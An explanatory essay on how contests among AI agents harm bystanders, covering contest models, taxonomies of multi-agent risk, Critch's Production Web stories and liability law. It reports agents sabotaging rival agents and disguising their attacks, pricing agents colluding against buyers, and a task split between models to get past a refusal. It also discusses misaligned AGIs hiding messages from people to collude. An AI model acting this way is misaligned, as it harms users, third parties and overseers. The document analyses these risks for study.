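# Humans as bystanders harmed by conflict among competing AI agents

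## Who the bystanders are and how they get hurt

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. When agents with different owners or instructions compete, people who have no part in the competition can end up worse off. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a test in which researchers told three copies of one language model to rewrite the software on a shared server, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly stopped one another's programs. On a working server, the same conflict could harm bystanders by stopping customers' orders from going through and leaving engineers unable to log in.

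"Agent" here covers anything from a fixed trading rule to a language model with a browser and a command line. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government. They include only agents that run on large language models, though they acknowledge that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also work in a loop of acting and observing. The wider definition fits this subject better because some of the clearest real cases, such as the US stock market crash of May 2010, involved trading programs far simpler than a chatbot.

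In a contest, agents with different owners or instructions seek something they cannot all have, such as a restaurant table, a profitable trade or control of a codebase. A bystander is a person harmed by a contest who neither entered it nor sent an agent into it. The part of the harm that falls on bystanders is the spillover, which economists call a negative externality.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rough way to estimate such harm. It defines expected harm as the probability of a failure multiplied by the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and the propagation, meaning how far the act repeats or spreads before somebody stops it. The externality is that product summed over every party the action reaches. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, but the purchasing agent in the paper's example placed forty before anyone looked. All else equal,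 that is forty times the expected harm. Contests between agents tend to increase propagation, because each agent's move can set off another's. The probability of a failure fits contests less well. On Anthropic's server, every copy was working on the job it had, and it is not obvious which of them failed.

Two related harms fall outside the subject because the people hurt are not bystanders. The first is an attack on humans by an AI system, whether on its own account or on a criminal's orders, where the injured person is the target. The second is harm that an agent does to its own user. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent whose buyer cuts its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the company that sent it bears the loss.

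Spillover from a contest also does not fit neatly into the usual division of AI risks into misuse (somebody uses the system to do wrong) and accidents (the system does something nobody intended). *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third kind, structural risk, in which the technology changes the conditions under which people compete, and harm follows even if nobody misuses anything and nothing breaks. When a risk is structural, changing one actor's behaviour often leaves the danger about the same. If one of the three copies on the server had given up, the other two would still have had incompatible orders.

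### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard taxonomy, which sorts failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their goals agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation where we want competition, as in a market. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy in February 2025, acknowledged that most of the dynamics behind these failures had not yet emerged. By August 2026, Anthropic was producing several of these dynamics in experiments.

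Miscoordination can hurt outsiders. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In simulated traffic, the two models together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The patient in the ambulance would suffer for this. But the two models had the same goal and lacked only a shared convention, and Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect such problems to fade as agents get better at communicating.

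They do not extend that expectation to conflict, where the problem lies in the agents' goals. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly overlapping interests that is not on the Pareto frontier. In such an outcome, at least one agent could have done better without any other agent doing worse.

Suppose two agents buy tickets through the same server. If both hold back, each earns 3. If one floods the server with requests, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both flood it, each earns 2. An agent earns more by flooding whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both flood, and each earns 2 instead of 3. People who buy tickets by hand lose nothing if both agents hold back, but together lose 5 if both flood. The total loss is then 7, but the definition of conflict covers only the agents' combined loss of 2. The other 5 is spillover, which the agents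 have no reason of their own to avoid.

Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict also excludes contests in which the agents' goals are completely opposed, because one side can gain only if the other loses, which leaves nothing to cooperate about. Such a fight can still wreck a server that other people use, so "contest" here covers both these fights and conflict as defined in their paper.

Agents can also harm bystanders by colluding instead of competing. When two pricing agents stop undercutting each other, their owners gain and customers pay more. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose in local markets with few competitors, even though the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 version of a study by Assad and colleagues, and report a 28% rise in markets with two competitors. Reid and colleagues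 cite the 2024 version, and report a rise of roughly 36% in markets with two or three. They also point out that collusion, unlike most failures among agents, usually benefits the firm that deployed the agent, so the firm has little reason to look for it.

Competing agents fall into conflict when each pursues its own instructions and nothing restrains them. Ending the conflict doesn't necessarily protect bystanders, because agents can end it by colluding at their expense. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, without the buyers having any say. One agent reasoned that a price war only reduced everyone's margin.

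### Four routes to an outsider

A contest can reach people outside it in at least four ways.

- It damages a resource that others share. In another Anthropic experiment, agents competing for space in a job queue sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 jobs.
- A blow hits the wrong target. During the Iraq war in 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard.
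- A defence shuts people out. A ticket site that tightens its checks against buying bots turns away a customer whose browser looks suspicious.
- Somebody passes the cost on in prices or fees. A shop pays for extra servers to absorb automated traffic and charges its customers more.

The shared resource can be something other than a machine, such as a town's restaurant tables. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant would be a nuisance, but a few hundred would leave no tables for people who telephone, and would leave restaurants with empty tables after the cancellations. They also suggest that assistants which constantly move their users' money to the best account could set off a bank run, in which case the shared resource is the bank's stability.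 Reid and colleagues describe a milder version in energy retail, where one supplier cuts its price slightly, a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once, the supplier raises its price to cope, and the agents all move to the next supplier. Neither the bank run nor the energy case has happened in this form. Economists use the term herding for this mechanism, in which many agents act alike at the same moment because they read the same signals.

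The missile case is an imperfect example, since no rival AI agent took part and the victims were allies in the same war. But it does show how people can fail to stop an attack on the wrong target. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. When two agents respond to each other in milliseconds, people may not have even that long to intervene. Agents can also disguise their attacks. Some of the copies in the server experiment planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. An agent that retaliates on such evidence will hit whoever the evidence points to.

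One of these routes to harm can lead to another. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical misconfigured agent that monitors prices by sending millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it down for everyone else. That company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it. It would naturally respond by restricting whole classes of visitors, including some humans, and then buying more capacity and passing the cost on to its customers. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that use online accounts on people's behalf, lists the corresponding harms to platforms and third parties: system load, fraud risk, privacy leakage and security vulnerabilities.

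The route through prices is the hardest of the four to judge. A higher price leaves the buyer worse off, but it is partly a transfer, because the seller may gain what the buyer loses. It is a net loss to society only to the extent that it pays for something wasteful, such as servers used only to handle bot traffic, or drives away buyers who would have paid a fair price.

### Doubtful cases

Many people are neither clearly in a contest nor clearly out of it. A small investor who sells shares by hand during a sudden crash chose to enter the market and knew that prices fall, but did not choose to join the race between trading algorithms. The part of the loss that bad news would have caused anyway is an ordinary risk of owning shares, and the part added by the algorithms' reactions to one another is spillover. The two parts are hard to measure in practice because nobody can observe the same crash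 without the algorithms. The distinction also works for restaurant bookings. Someone who loses a table to another diner has no complaint, but is a bystander if every table is held by software that will cancel most of its bookings.

Someone who has placed a standing order to sell if the price drops below some level is harder to classify, because the order is a crude trading rule. That person counts as a bystander here because the order does not adapt to beat other traders. A saver whose pension fund uses trading agents is also a bystander, because the saver did not deploy those agents and cannot recall them.

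The owner of a losing agent is a participant, not a bystander, because the owner sent the agent in. Losing the prize is a risk of taking part, even if the owner didn't know there was a contest. The owner's customers and colleagues can be bystanders. This definition is narrower than the one in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which counts everyone who was not party to the delegation as an outsider, and so includes a rival's lost revenue. If losing to a competitor counted as spillover, nearly all commerce would be spillover. Among platforms, a marketplace that invites agents in and takes a fee on each sale is a participant, but the owner of a small website that other people's agents overload is a bystander.

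Most of these bystanders are in a weak position after they are harmed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, yet those people rarely received notice, a reference for identifying the action, or a way to challenge it. The person who needs a remedy is often not the person who gave the agent permission.

### Where the views divide

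Much of the disagreement is about alignment, which here means that an agent does what its owner or user intends. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents can produce disastrous results together even when each is aligned and their objectives are very similar. Reid and colleagues likewise conclude that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. The counterargument is that owners usually also intend to obey the law, keep their customers and leave the server running, so an agent that served all those intentions well would avoid causing most damage.

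*Delegation Rights* makes an optimistic assumption of this kind, that more investment on the agent's side always lowers the cost to platforms and third parties. It models that cost as K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i), where i is the investment, ρ₀ is the baseline risk and ρ₁ is how well the investment reduces it. With ρ₀ at 100 and ρ₁ at 1, the cost is 50 when i is 1 and 10 when i is 9, and it never reaches zero. The formula cannot settle whether the assumption holds when the investment goes into beating a rival agent.

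People also disagree about whether to blame rivalry or faulty software. *Who Owns This Agent?* traces harm by well-meaning operators to agents with badly specified goals, wrong settings or too much scope, and to hostile text that hijacks them, all of which are engineering faults. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to competitive pressure in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

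It is unclear whether more capable agents would settle their disputes. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* raises the counterargument that advanced AI could improve destructive dynamics as well as worsen them, and that it is not obvious which effect is larger. It also doubts that any worsening would be severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. Hammond and colleagues warn that when agents' goals conflict with the outcome people want, greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. Anthropic's researchers concluded from their experiments that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents naturally leads to coordination.

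The practical dispute is over circuit breakers and protocols. A circuit breaker pauses or limits activity for everyone in a system once some measure crosses a threshold. A protocol sets shared rules for how agents interact, such as who goes first, how fast they may act and how they identify themselves. Reid and colleagues propose both, including compulsory delays before an agent's decision takes effect in a market. A circuit breaker works without the agents' cooperation, but only after trouble has begun, and it can stop the bystanders' business as well as the agents'. A protocol can take effect earlier if the agents follow it or the system they run on can enforce it.

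## The case that safe agents can still do harm together

Much of the technical research on AI safety has dealt with one AI system working for one person. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call this single/single delegation. They doubt it would last long once powerful systems existed, because outsiders would want a share of control, the makers would have reason to sell copies, and other laboratories would try to build the same thing. Many people would then delegate to many systems, which they call multi/multi delegation. They are concerned with human extinction, as a possibility to guard against and not a forecast, but the move from one system to many matters for smaller harms too.

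Even if every developer solved single/single delegation, people could still be harmed by what the agents did to one another. Hammond and colleagues argue this under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough". In the thin sense of "alignment", an agent only has to serve its owner, but some writers use a thicker sense in which it must also do good. An agent that floods a ticket server to get its owner a seat is aligned in the thin sense but probably not in the thick one. The claim is much easier to establish for thin alignment, and someone using the thick sense can reject it while agreeing on all the facts.

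### Two obedient agents and one prize

A small model from the economics of conflict makes the claim precise. Two agents compete for a prize worth V to whichever owner gets it. One agent spends x on winning and its rival spends y. The spending could be money, computing time or requests to a server, as long as it has the same units as the prize. Each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so the first agent's expected profit is

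V·x/(x+y) − x.

An agent that serves its owner perfectly chooses x to make this as large as possible. One more unit of spending costs 1 and raises the expected winnings by V·y/(x+y)², so the agent keeps adding units until

V·y/(x+y)² = 1.

The rival's condition is the same with x and y swapped, so both conditions hold only if x = y. Setting y = x gives V/(4x) = 1, so each agent spends V/4. If V is 100, each spends 25, wins half the time, and earns its owner 50 − 25 = 25 on average. Neither owner could do better by changing only their own agent's spending.

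Suppose each unit of spending causes bystanders a loss of h. If h is 0.5, the two agents' total spending of 50 causes a loss of 25. For n agents with total spending S, the condition becomes V·(S − x)/S² = 1. Each agent spends x = S/n, so total spending is V(n−1)/n. Ten agents therefore spend 9 each, or 90 in all, and bystanders lose 45, even though no agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed anybody.

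The agents never take h into account, so there is no limit on what bystanders can lose. If h were 100 instead of 0.5, bystanders would lose 5,000 when two agents fought over a prize worth 100. The agents' own combined spending always stays below V. The model also helps explain why Hammond and colleagues don't expect similar objectives to prevent disaster. Two owners could agree about everything except who should get the prize, and their agents would still spend V/4 each, because anything that both owners want equally and the contest doesn't affect has no bearing on how much each agent spends.

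Hammond and colleagues think that situations where one side can gain only at the other's expense are fairly rare in practice, and that well-meaning people are often drawn into conflicts anyway. They therefore want safety researchers to work more on agents that can cooperate on their owners' behalf. They expect agents to help less when the owners are bitterly opposed, and suggest that not deploying agents at all may at least avoid making the conflict worse.

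### What one agent's restraint achieves

Suppose one of the two owners cares about a bystander's loss as much as their own, so their agent treats each unit of spending as costing 1.5. That agent now spends 16 and its rival spends 24, so bystanders lose 20 instead of 25. The considerate owner's average profit falls from 25 to 24, while the rival's rises to 36.

In a contest among ten agents, one agent's restraint protects bystanders much less. The other nine spend 88.9 between them, so the considerate agent's first unit of spending would add only about 1.13 to its expected winnings. It counts that unit as costing 1.5, so it stays out and earns nothing. Bystanders lose 44.4 instead of 45. At this value of h, a lone considerate agent drops out of any contest with four or more contenders.

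In the Noema essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) tell a story with the same structure. A hundred fishing boats are heading out when a radio message warns of whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and come home with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. Laws and reputation give human captains some reason to hold back, but Bariach and Law think AI agents have nothing comparable yet. "Unruly swarms" is their term for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning the agents one at a time.

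Bariach and Law give two reasons to expect such swarms. A collective of aligned agents may not itself be aligned, and no real environment will contain only aligned agents. The contest model supports the first reason, because every agent in it is aligned in the thin sense. The fishing story supports only the second, since it depends on ten captains ignoring the warning. Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential and say that safer agents make a safer environment more likely, but they argue for equally serious investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

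A charge on spending changes those conditions for every agent at once. If each owner must pay an extra h for every unit spent, a unit costs 1 + h, and total spending falls to V(n−1)/(n(1+h)). The table shows the bystanders' loss when V is 100 and h is 0.5.

| Number of agents | No restraint | One owner counts the harm | Every owner pays a charge of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 45 | 44.4 | 30 |

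The charge leaves the owners no worse off on average, because the two agents now spend 33.3 and pay 16.7 in charges, which adds up to the 50 they spent before. The money collected would also exactly cover the bystanders' remaining loss, if somebody passed it on to them. But the agents still use up 33.3 competing for a prize that already existed.

### Processes that outlast their participants

Shutting down one of the ten agents would also cut the bystanders' loss only to 44.4. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) discusses situations like this. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to play out in much the same way whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. People at the front and back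 may also swap places along the way. Keeping one person away from the restaurant can be harder than persuading the whole group to go somewhere else.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains it in terms of roles. To understand why a market went wrong, it can be more useful to ask whether it had monopolies, unions or captured regulators than to study what one firm did.

Critch's main illustration is a set of invented stories about a "Production Web". In one, companies adopt software that automates their managers, and in another they automate their engineers first. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter ones give way or fall behind. All of them end with automated companies trading among themselves and using up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch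 attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which works as a control loop because a company that automates less than its rivals must automate more or lose its place.

The Production Web is a weaker example of aligned agents doing harm than the contest model. In the stories, the companies' true objectives are opaque sets of parameters that turn out to conflict with human survival. As critics of the post pointed out, this sounds like an ordinary alignment failure.

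The competition is clearer in "Flash War", another story in Critch's post. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and set it to answer any attack with total retaliation. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In a variant, people read the system's output and give the order themselves, and everyone still dies. A technical fault starts the war in both versions, and Critch accepts that more reliable detection would make such a war less likely. But the fault is fatal only because both countries rely on threats to deter each other and have no way to de-escalate.

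Critch recommends both giving agents strong preferences against harming people and reducing the competitive pressure those agents face. Critch considers some agent-agnostic processes beneficial, including the routines that keep high-reliability organisations running safely whoever is on duty. The stories are fiction, so they can illustrate how a harm might come about but aren't evidence of how often it would.

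### Harm without a culprit

Bystanders harmed in this way may have nobody to hold responsible. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group releases a powerful AI system that lacks some key ability. Around the same time, another group publishes an open-source algorithm, which the system learns about and uses to gain that ability. Neither group built the dangerous system on its own. Critch and Krueger compare the two groups to countries that each follow their own economic incentives and keep emitting carbon, and warn of a build-up of "AI pollution".

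Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues that measured the harm models can do in combination. In the study, an attacker splits a task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one with fewer restrictions. When the task was writing vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the pair succeeded 43% of the time. This is good evidence that testing models separately can miss what they do together, but we can infer little from it about contests between aligned agents, because a person was deliberately misusing the models and had already removed the weaker one's safeguards.

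Contracts between agents raise a similar problem of responsibility. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that when thousands of agents bargain with one another, they settle on going prices and standard terms. Each owner authorises their own agent's bargains, but no one authorises the terms that become standard. In an experiment Baronchelli helped run, language-model agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as a partner. Whole populations could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference by itself. This supports Bariach and Law's claim that the collective can differ from its members, although the agents were trying to agree and the choice of name hurt nobody.

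### Civilians in a war between AIs

The most extreme version of the argument concerns superintelligent AI systems, which would be far more capable than people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, ask in a draft paper posted to an online forum whether humanity would be safer with one superintelligence or with many. Their main worry about many is that they could fight a long, indecisive war in which humanity could become a "civilian casualty". This could happen even if many of the systems were on humanity's side.

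Still, they tentatively prefer many superintelligences to one. They ask the reader to suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, which is roughly alignment in the thick sense. With only one system, humanity has a one in ten chance of getting a friendly one. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would advocate for people, and humans might also keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. If the chances are independent, a group of ten systems would include at least one friendly one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Copies of a single model would not be independent, so they would offer much less of this protection.

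The contest model supports the opposite conclusion, since going from two agents to ten raised the bystanders' loss from 25 to 45. Which effect is larger depends on how often the systems would fight, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that frequent enough conflict could make a single superintelligence safer. Their paper doesn't establish how frequent conflict would be. In their basic model, a first mover defeats its rival if it can attack in less time than the rival's lag in development plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. The model assumes that the two cannot avoid the fight by bargaining. It predicts how many superintelligences survive, but leaves out the harm their fighting does to everyone else.

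### Where the argument is weak

The contest model includes only the harm that spending does to bystanders, but spending may also help them. When delivery firms' agents compete by sending out more vans, the vans clog the streets but also bring people's parcels sooner. If each unit of spending did 0.7 of good and 0.5 of harm, a contest between two agents would leave bystanders better off by 10, and the charge would cut that gain to 6.7. Hammond and colleagues say they almost entirely neglect the upsides of multi-agent systems, so their report can't show how often competition among agents is a net loss for bystanders.

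Owners may also care about bystanders, or act as if they do because they fear lawsuits and lost customers. If every owner counted the bystanders' loss in full, the result would be the same as under the charge, with losses of 16.7 and 30. Damage also may not grow in proportion to spending. A server might absorb the first 60 units and then crash, so two agents would do no harm but ten would do a lot.

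Two agents could also agree to spend only 1 each. Both owners would then earn 49 instead of 25, and bystanders would lose 1 instead of 25. But each agent would have a strong reason to cheat. Against a rival that spends 1, the best choice is to spend 9, which wins 90% of the time and earns 81. The agreement is likely to hold only if somebody can punish cheating, or if the agents meet so often that cheating would reduce their later earnings.

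Critch and Krueger give historical examples of both success and failure at this kind of coordination. The successes are the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals, which countries signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and the technical standards of the internet, which volunteers set with no formal hierarchy. The failures are the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind new weapons, and the stock market crash of May 2010. Agents that act within milliseconds leave no time for negotiations like those over ozone. The internet standards are a more encouraging precedent, because people agreed on them in advance and machines then followed them at any speed. Critch and Krueger don't predict whether coordination will succeed, but they think it wise to work out solutions before they are urgently needed.

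The view makes testable predictions. If a shared system's rules stay the same while each agent gets better at serving its owner, the damage to bystanders should not fall much. Where agents compete for a fixed prize under those rules, the damage should grow with the number of rivals. If the damage fell in one system after another without any new charge, limit or protocol, the view would be wrong about the cause. The view would also be weaker if investigators of real incidents kept finding that one agent had disobeyed its owner and that fixing it ended the harm.

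A fair test would have to establish, before anything goes wrong, what the owners want. After an accident, nearly any owner will deny having wanted the damage, which makes every case look like a failure of alignment. A supporter of the view can just as easily blame competition. Researchers could record the agents' instructions in advance and ask owners which side effects they would accept. This is easiest in experiments, where the researchers write the instructions.

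## The case for relying on better agents, competition and existing law

Someone can accept that obedient agents hurt bystanders and still doubt that agents need new rules. Developers already try to make each agent more reliable, companies compete for customers, and courts order people to pay for harm they cause. New rules would have drawbacks, so it matters how much these pressures would reduce the harm without them.

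### Better agents

Much of the argument for better agents comes from the discussion of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the post that contains the Production Web stories. Several critics asked why the automated companies would use up air and water that their own shareholders need to live. A company that served its shareholders faithfully would automate just as fast, trade with the same partners and produce just as much, but use the proceeds as they wished. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories. Its automated chief executive would warn the board early, because its members would die with everyone else.

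On this reading, the disaster would not have happened if the machines had not failed their own users. One critic thought that reasonably well-aligned systems, which try to help their users and don't lie to them, would remove most of the risk.

Critch replied that companies that care about people lose ground to companies that only reinvest. The critics thought this handicap was tiny. One estimated that if nearly everyone saved 99% of their income and one owner saved 95%, that owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about 31%, and the owner still ends up almost 7,000 times richer.

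Critch thinks small advantages matter because nobody reacts to them. A faction in one country favours efficiency over human values, in steps too small to alarm the country's leaders, and the rival country eventually copies it to keep up. Critch also objected to treating alignment as all-or-nothing. If a system gets each decision right with probability 0.9999, its chance of getting all of a million independent decisions right is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. That is a good reason not to treat 0.9999 as 1, but most wrong decisions don't end in catastrophe.

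Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Critch imagines a board that tells its automated chief executive to move faster and check in less often, because rival boards have done the same. Critch calls this executive highly aligned because it follows its instructions, while a critic called it a central example of misalignment because it drifts further and further from what the board wants. Under either definition, the board would prefer every company to slow down, and improving its own executive doesn't achieve that.

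The critics expected governments to step in. One pointed out in 2021 that, in a world economy of about $130 trillion, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion. The critic argued that a few governments could therefore force a slowdown, and that their aligned AI advisers would tell them they would die without one. The critic accepted that this might fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers acted. Critch was less hopeful, and put the chance of human extinction this century from such a race between cultures at 10% or more.

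Another participant retold the "Flash War" story with loyal AI systems. Leaders delegate military decisions to systems that are bad at this one task. The systems recommend automatic threats in good faith, and the threats are triggered. A critic doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over control to systems that couldn't forecast the result. The participant replied that leaders might trust the systems in war because the systems had done well at other things.

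The critics acknowledged that even perfectly loyal agents could fall into a wasteful fight, but suggested that owners could ask aligned agents to find a solution. An agent might redesign itself to cooperate if it saw some chance that its rivals would do the same. Greater capability may not produce such agreements, though, and an agreement between two agents may still leave out everyone else's interests, as it did when Anthropic's pricing agents agreed on minimum prices.

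Nearly all of this debate concerns extinction, which would kill the owners too, so they change what they do when a loyal adviser warns them. The argument is weaker for smaller harms that fall on other people. If a trading firm profits from a crash in which a saver sells at the bottom, the firm's loyal agent can report the saver's loss accurately and the firm can still carry on as before. Even a company's own shareholders can be harmed this way. Another participant noted that a person can own shares in a company that poisons their town, gain on the shares and still be worse off.

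For better agents to protect bystanders, then, owners must want to spare them, or have some other reason to.

### Bargaining on a bystander's behalf

Competition can give owners such a reason and can also help outsiders directly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, survey economic models in which AI shoppers change prices. In one, an AI adviser slants its recommendations so that a monopolist profits most by charging less. In another, the gap between what people want and what their agents buy lowers market prices, and consumers can be better off overall despite the agents' mistakes. If a seller charges everyone the same price, people who shop without an agent benefit too.

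These results are theoretical and depend on what kind of mistakes the agents make. Hadfield and Koh point out that mistaken purchases don't distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If many copies of one model were all biased towards the same marketplace, their mistakes would not be independent or average out to zero.

Lower prices also don't help someone who breathes a delivery truck's fumes. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that agents negotiate over such side effects. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy enough. Usually it isn't, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Economists call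 these burdens transaction costs, and Krier expects personal AI agents to cut them drastically.

In Krier's main example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma announces a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street. The truck's agent compares the total "clean air fee" from all the households with the cost of a detour. Suppose the detour would cost the truck's owner $6. If 40 households ask for 10 cents each, the owner pays $4 and the truck drives through. If 80 households do, the fee is $8 and the truck takes the detour. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the other agents drop the price to zero or pay to clear the road.

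Agents could also organise people who rarely organise themselves. Krier imagines 10,000 residents near a factory whose agents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution. If a developer wanted to build in a neighbourhood, each resident would enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine the figures into one offer. Krier argues that residents would then do best to answer honestly, because an inflated figure can prevent the deal without raising the payment.

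That isn't always true. Suppose three residents would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and each is paid whatever the most reluctant one asks. The developer pays $90,000 in total. If the project is worth $150,000 to the developer, the third resident can ask for $50,000 and get it. Krier's partial answer is to tax people on the price they name. At 1% a year, someone who demanded $10 million to allow a project would owe $100,000 a year.

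A bystander can benefit only if somebody represents them. Krier suggests vouchers for agents, publicly funded agents on the model of public defenders, and perhaps a legal right to have one. The bystander also needs a legal right that others would pay for. If the truck has the right to use the street, the residents must pay to keep it away. Krier would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. He accepts that wealth would still affect the outcome. A poor farmer who needs cash may sell a rich factory the right to pollute, even if the pollution does more damage than the price covers.

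AI agents could make agreement harder to reach even as they lower transaction costs. Hadfield and Koh cite an old result in economics that a person can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree. Owners can choose software's preferences more freely than a human negotiator's, so each may send an agent that holds out for more, and deals that would have helped both sides may collapse. A reader of Krier's essay added that some transaction costs are useful. When AI makes tailored job applications almost effortless to send, employers receive many of them and learn less about who really wants the job.

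The truck is also an easier case than most contests, because its route is known in advance and the residents know whose fumes they are breathing. Before a flash crash, no trading firm plans to hurt savers, and no single firm can offer to prevent the crash. A saver's agent would have to make a deal in advance with every firm whose orders might combine to cause one. The agents would then be negotiating shared trading rules, which is close to what supporters of protocols want.

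Krier argues that bargaining still needs the state. The truck's promise to pay is worth little unless a court can enforce it, and the state must still set limits that agents can't pay to get around. Krier's examples include a ban on using agents to take a hospital offline.

### Rivals as a check

Some people hope that competing AIs would restrain one another without additional safeguards. If several superintelligent systems all have goals that differ from humanity's, their goals probably differ from one another's too. People might then have each system supervise the others and reward it for exposing their misconduct.

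Thane Ruthenis argues against relying on this in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit the same population, and rival colonial powers have cooperated against the people whose land they both wanted. Ruthenis thinks this is because the powerful can negotiate with one another faster and more often than with the weak.

In the essay's main story, a member of a tribe tries to play two invading nations off against each other. The tribesman makes one of them a good offer to help set a trap. But the two nations' envoys meet far more often than either meets the tribesman. They let hints of the plot slip as they try to outdo each other, and soon the second nation can make a better counter-offer. Superintelligent systems would have a greater advantage over people. They could hide messages in ordinary text, inspect one another's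 code, or agree to build a successor whose goals combined all of theirs. Humans could not take part in such an agreement if they had no way to check it.

A commenter replied that some of the systems would probably be partly aligned with humanity, and that these would form a natural alliance around human interests, like the Allies in the Second World War. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly hope that a large population of superintelligences would include some friendly ones. The commenter's argument fails if almost none of the systems care about humans, which is the situation Ruthenis considers.

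Both sides argue from historical analogies, which can't establish how software would behave. A loyal personal agent of the kind Krier describes would let its owner negotiate as fast as everyone else, which would answer much of Ruthenis's objection. But somebody would have to make that agent loyal first, so rivalry among agents can't replace alignment.

The same limit applies to ordinary companies. A firm gains by reporting that a rival's agent is flooding a shared server, because the flood slows the firm's own agent. It has no such reason to report a practice that both firms profit from. Rivalry protects bystanders only when rivals gain more from exposing a harmful practice than from taking part in it.

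### Sending the bill to the owner

Liability can protect people who have no one representing them in a bargain. A company that expects to pay for a stranger's loss has a reason to prevent it, even if the stranger does not know the agents are competing.

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. Under this formula, skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

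Product liability mostly concerns the maker. The victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but in principle does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In practice, proving a defect can differ little from proving carelessness, because many American courts judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

Both kinds of liability protect people's bodies and property better than their money. Many courts refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss when the victim had no contract or other special relationship with the defendant. A pedestrian hit by one of two racing delivery robots has a familiar claim, but a saver who sold during a market crash caused by trading agents, or a diner who found every table booked by other people's agents, may have no claim even if the agents' owners were plainly careless. Many losses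 from contests between agents are financial, so this is a serious gap in the argument for relying on existing law.

Hadfield and Koh identify another gap, which is that few areas of law hold people responsible for events they could not foresee or avoid. Even strict product liability makes exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour by users and for outside causes the maker couldn't control. Under the traditional law of agency, which governs people who act for others, an employer or client is responsible only for acts within the authority they gave or appeared to give. An owner who tells an AI agent to "go make $1 million" has given it very vague authority and may not be able to control what it does next.

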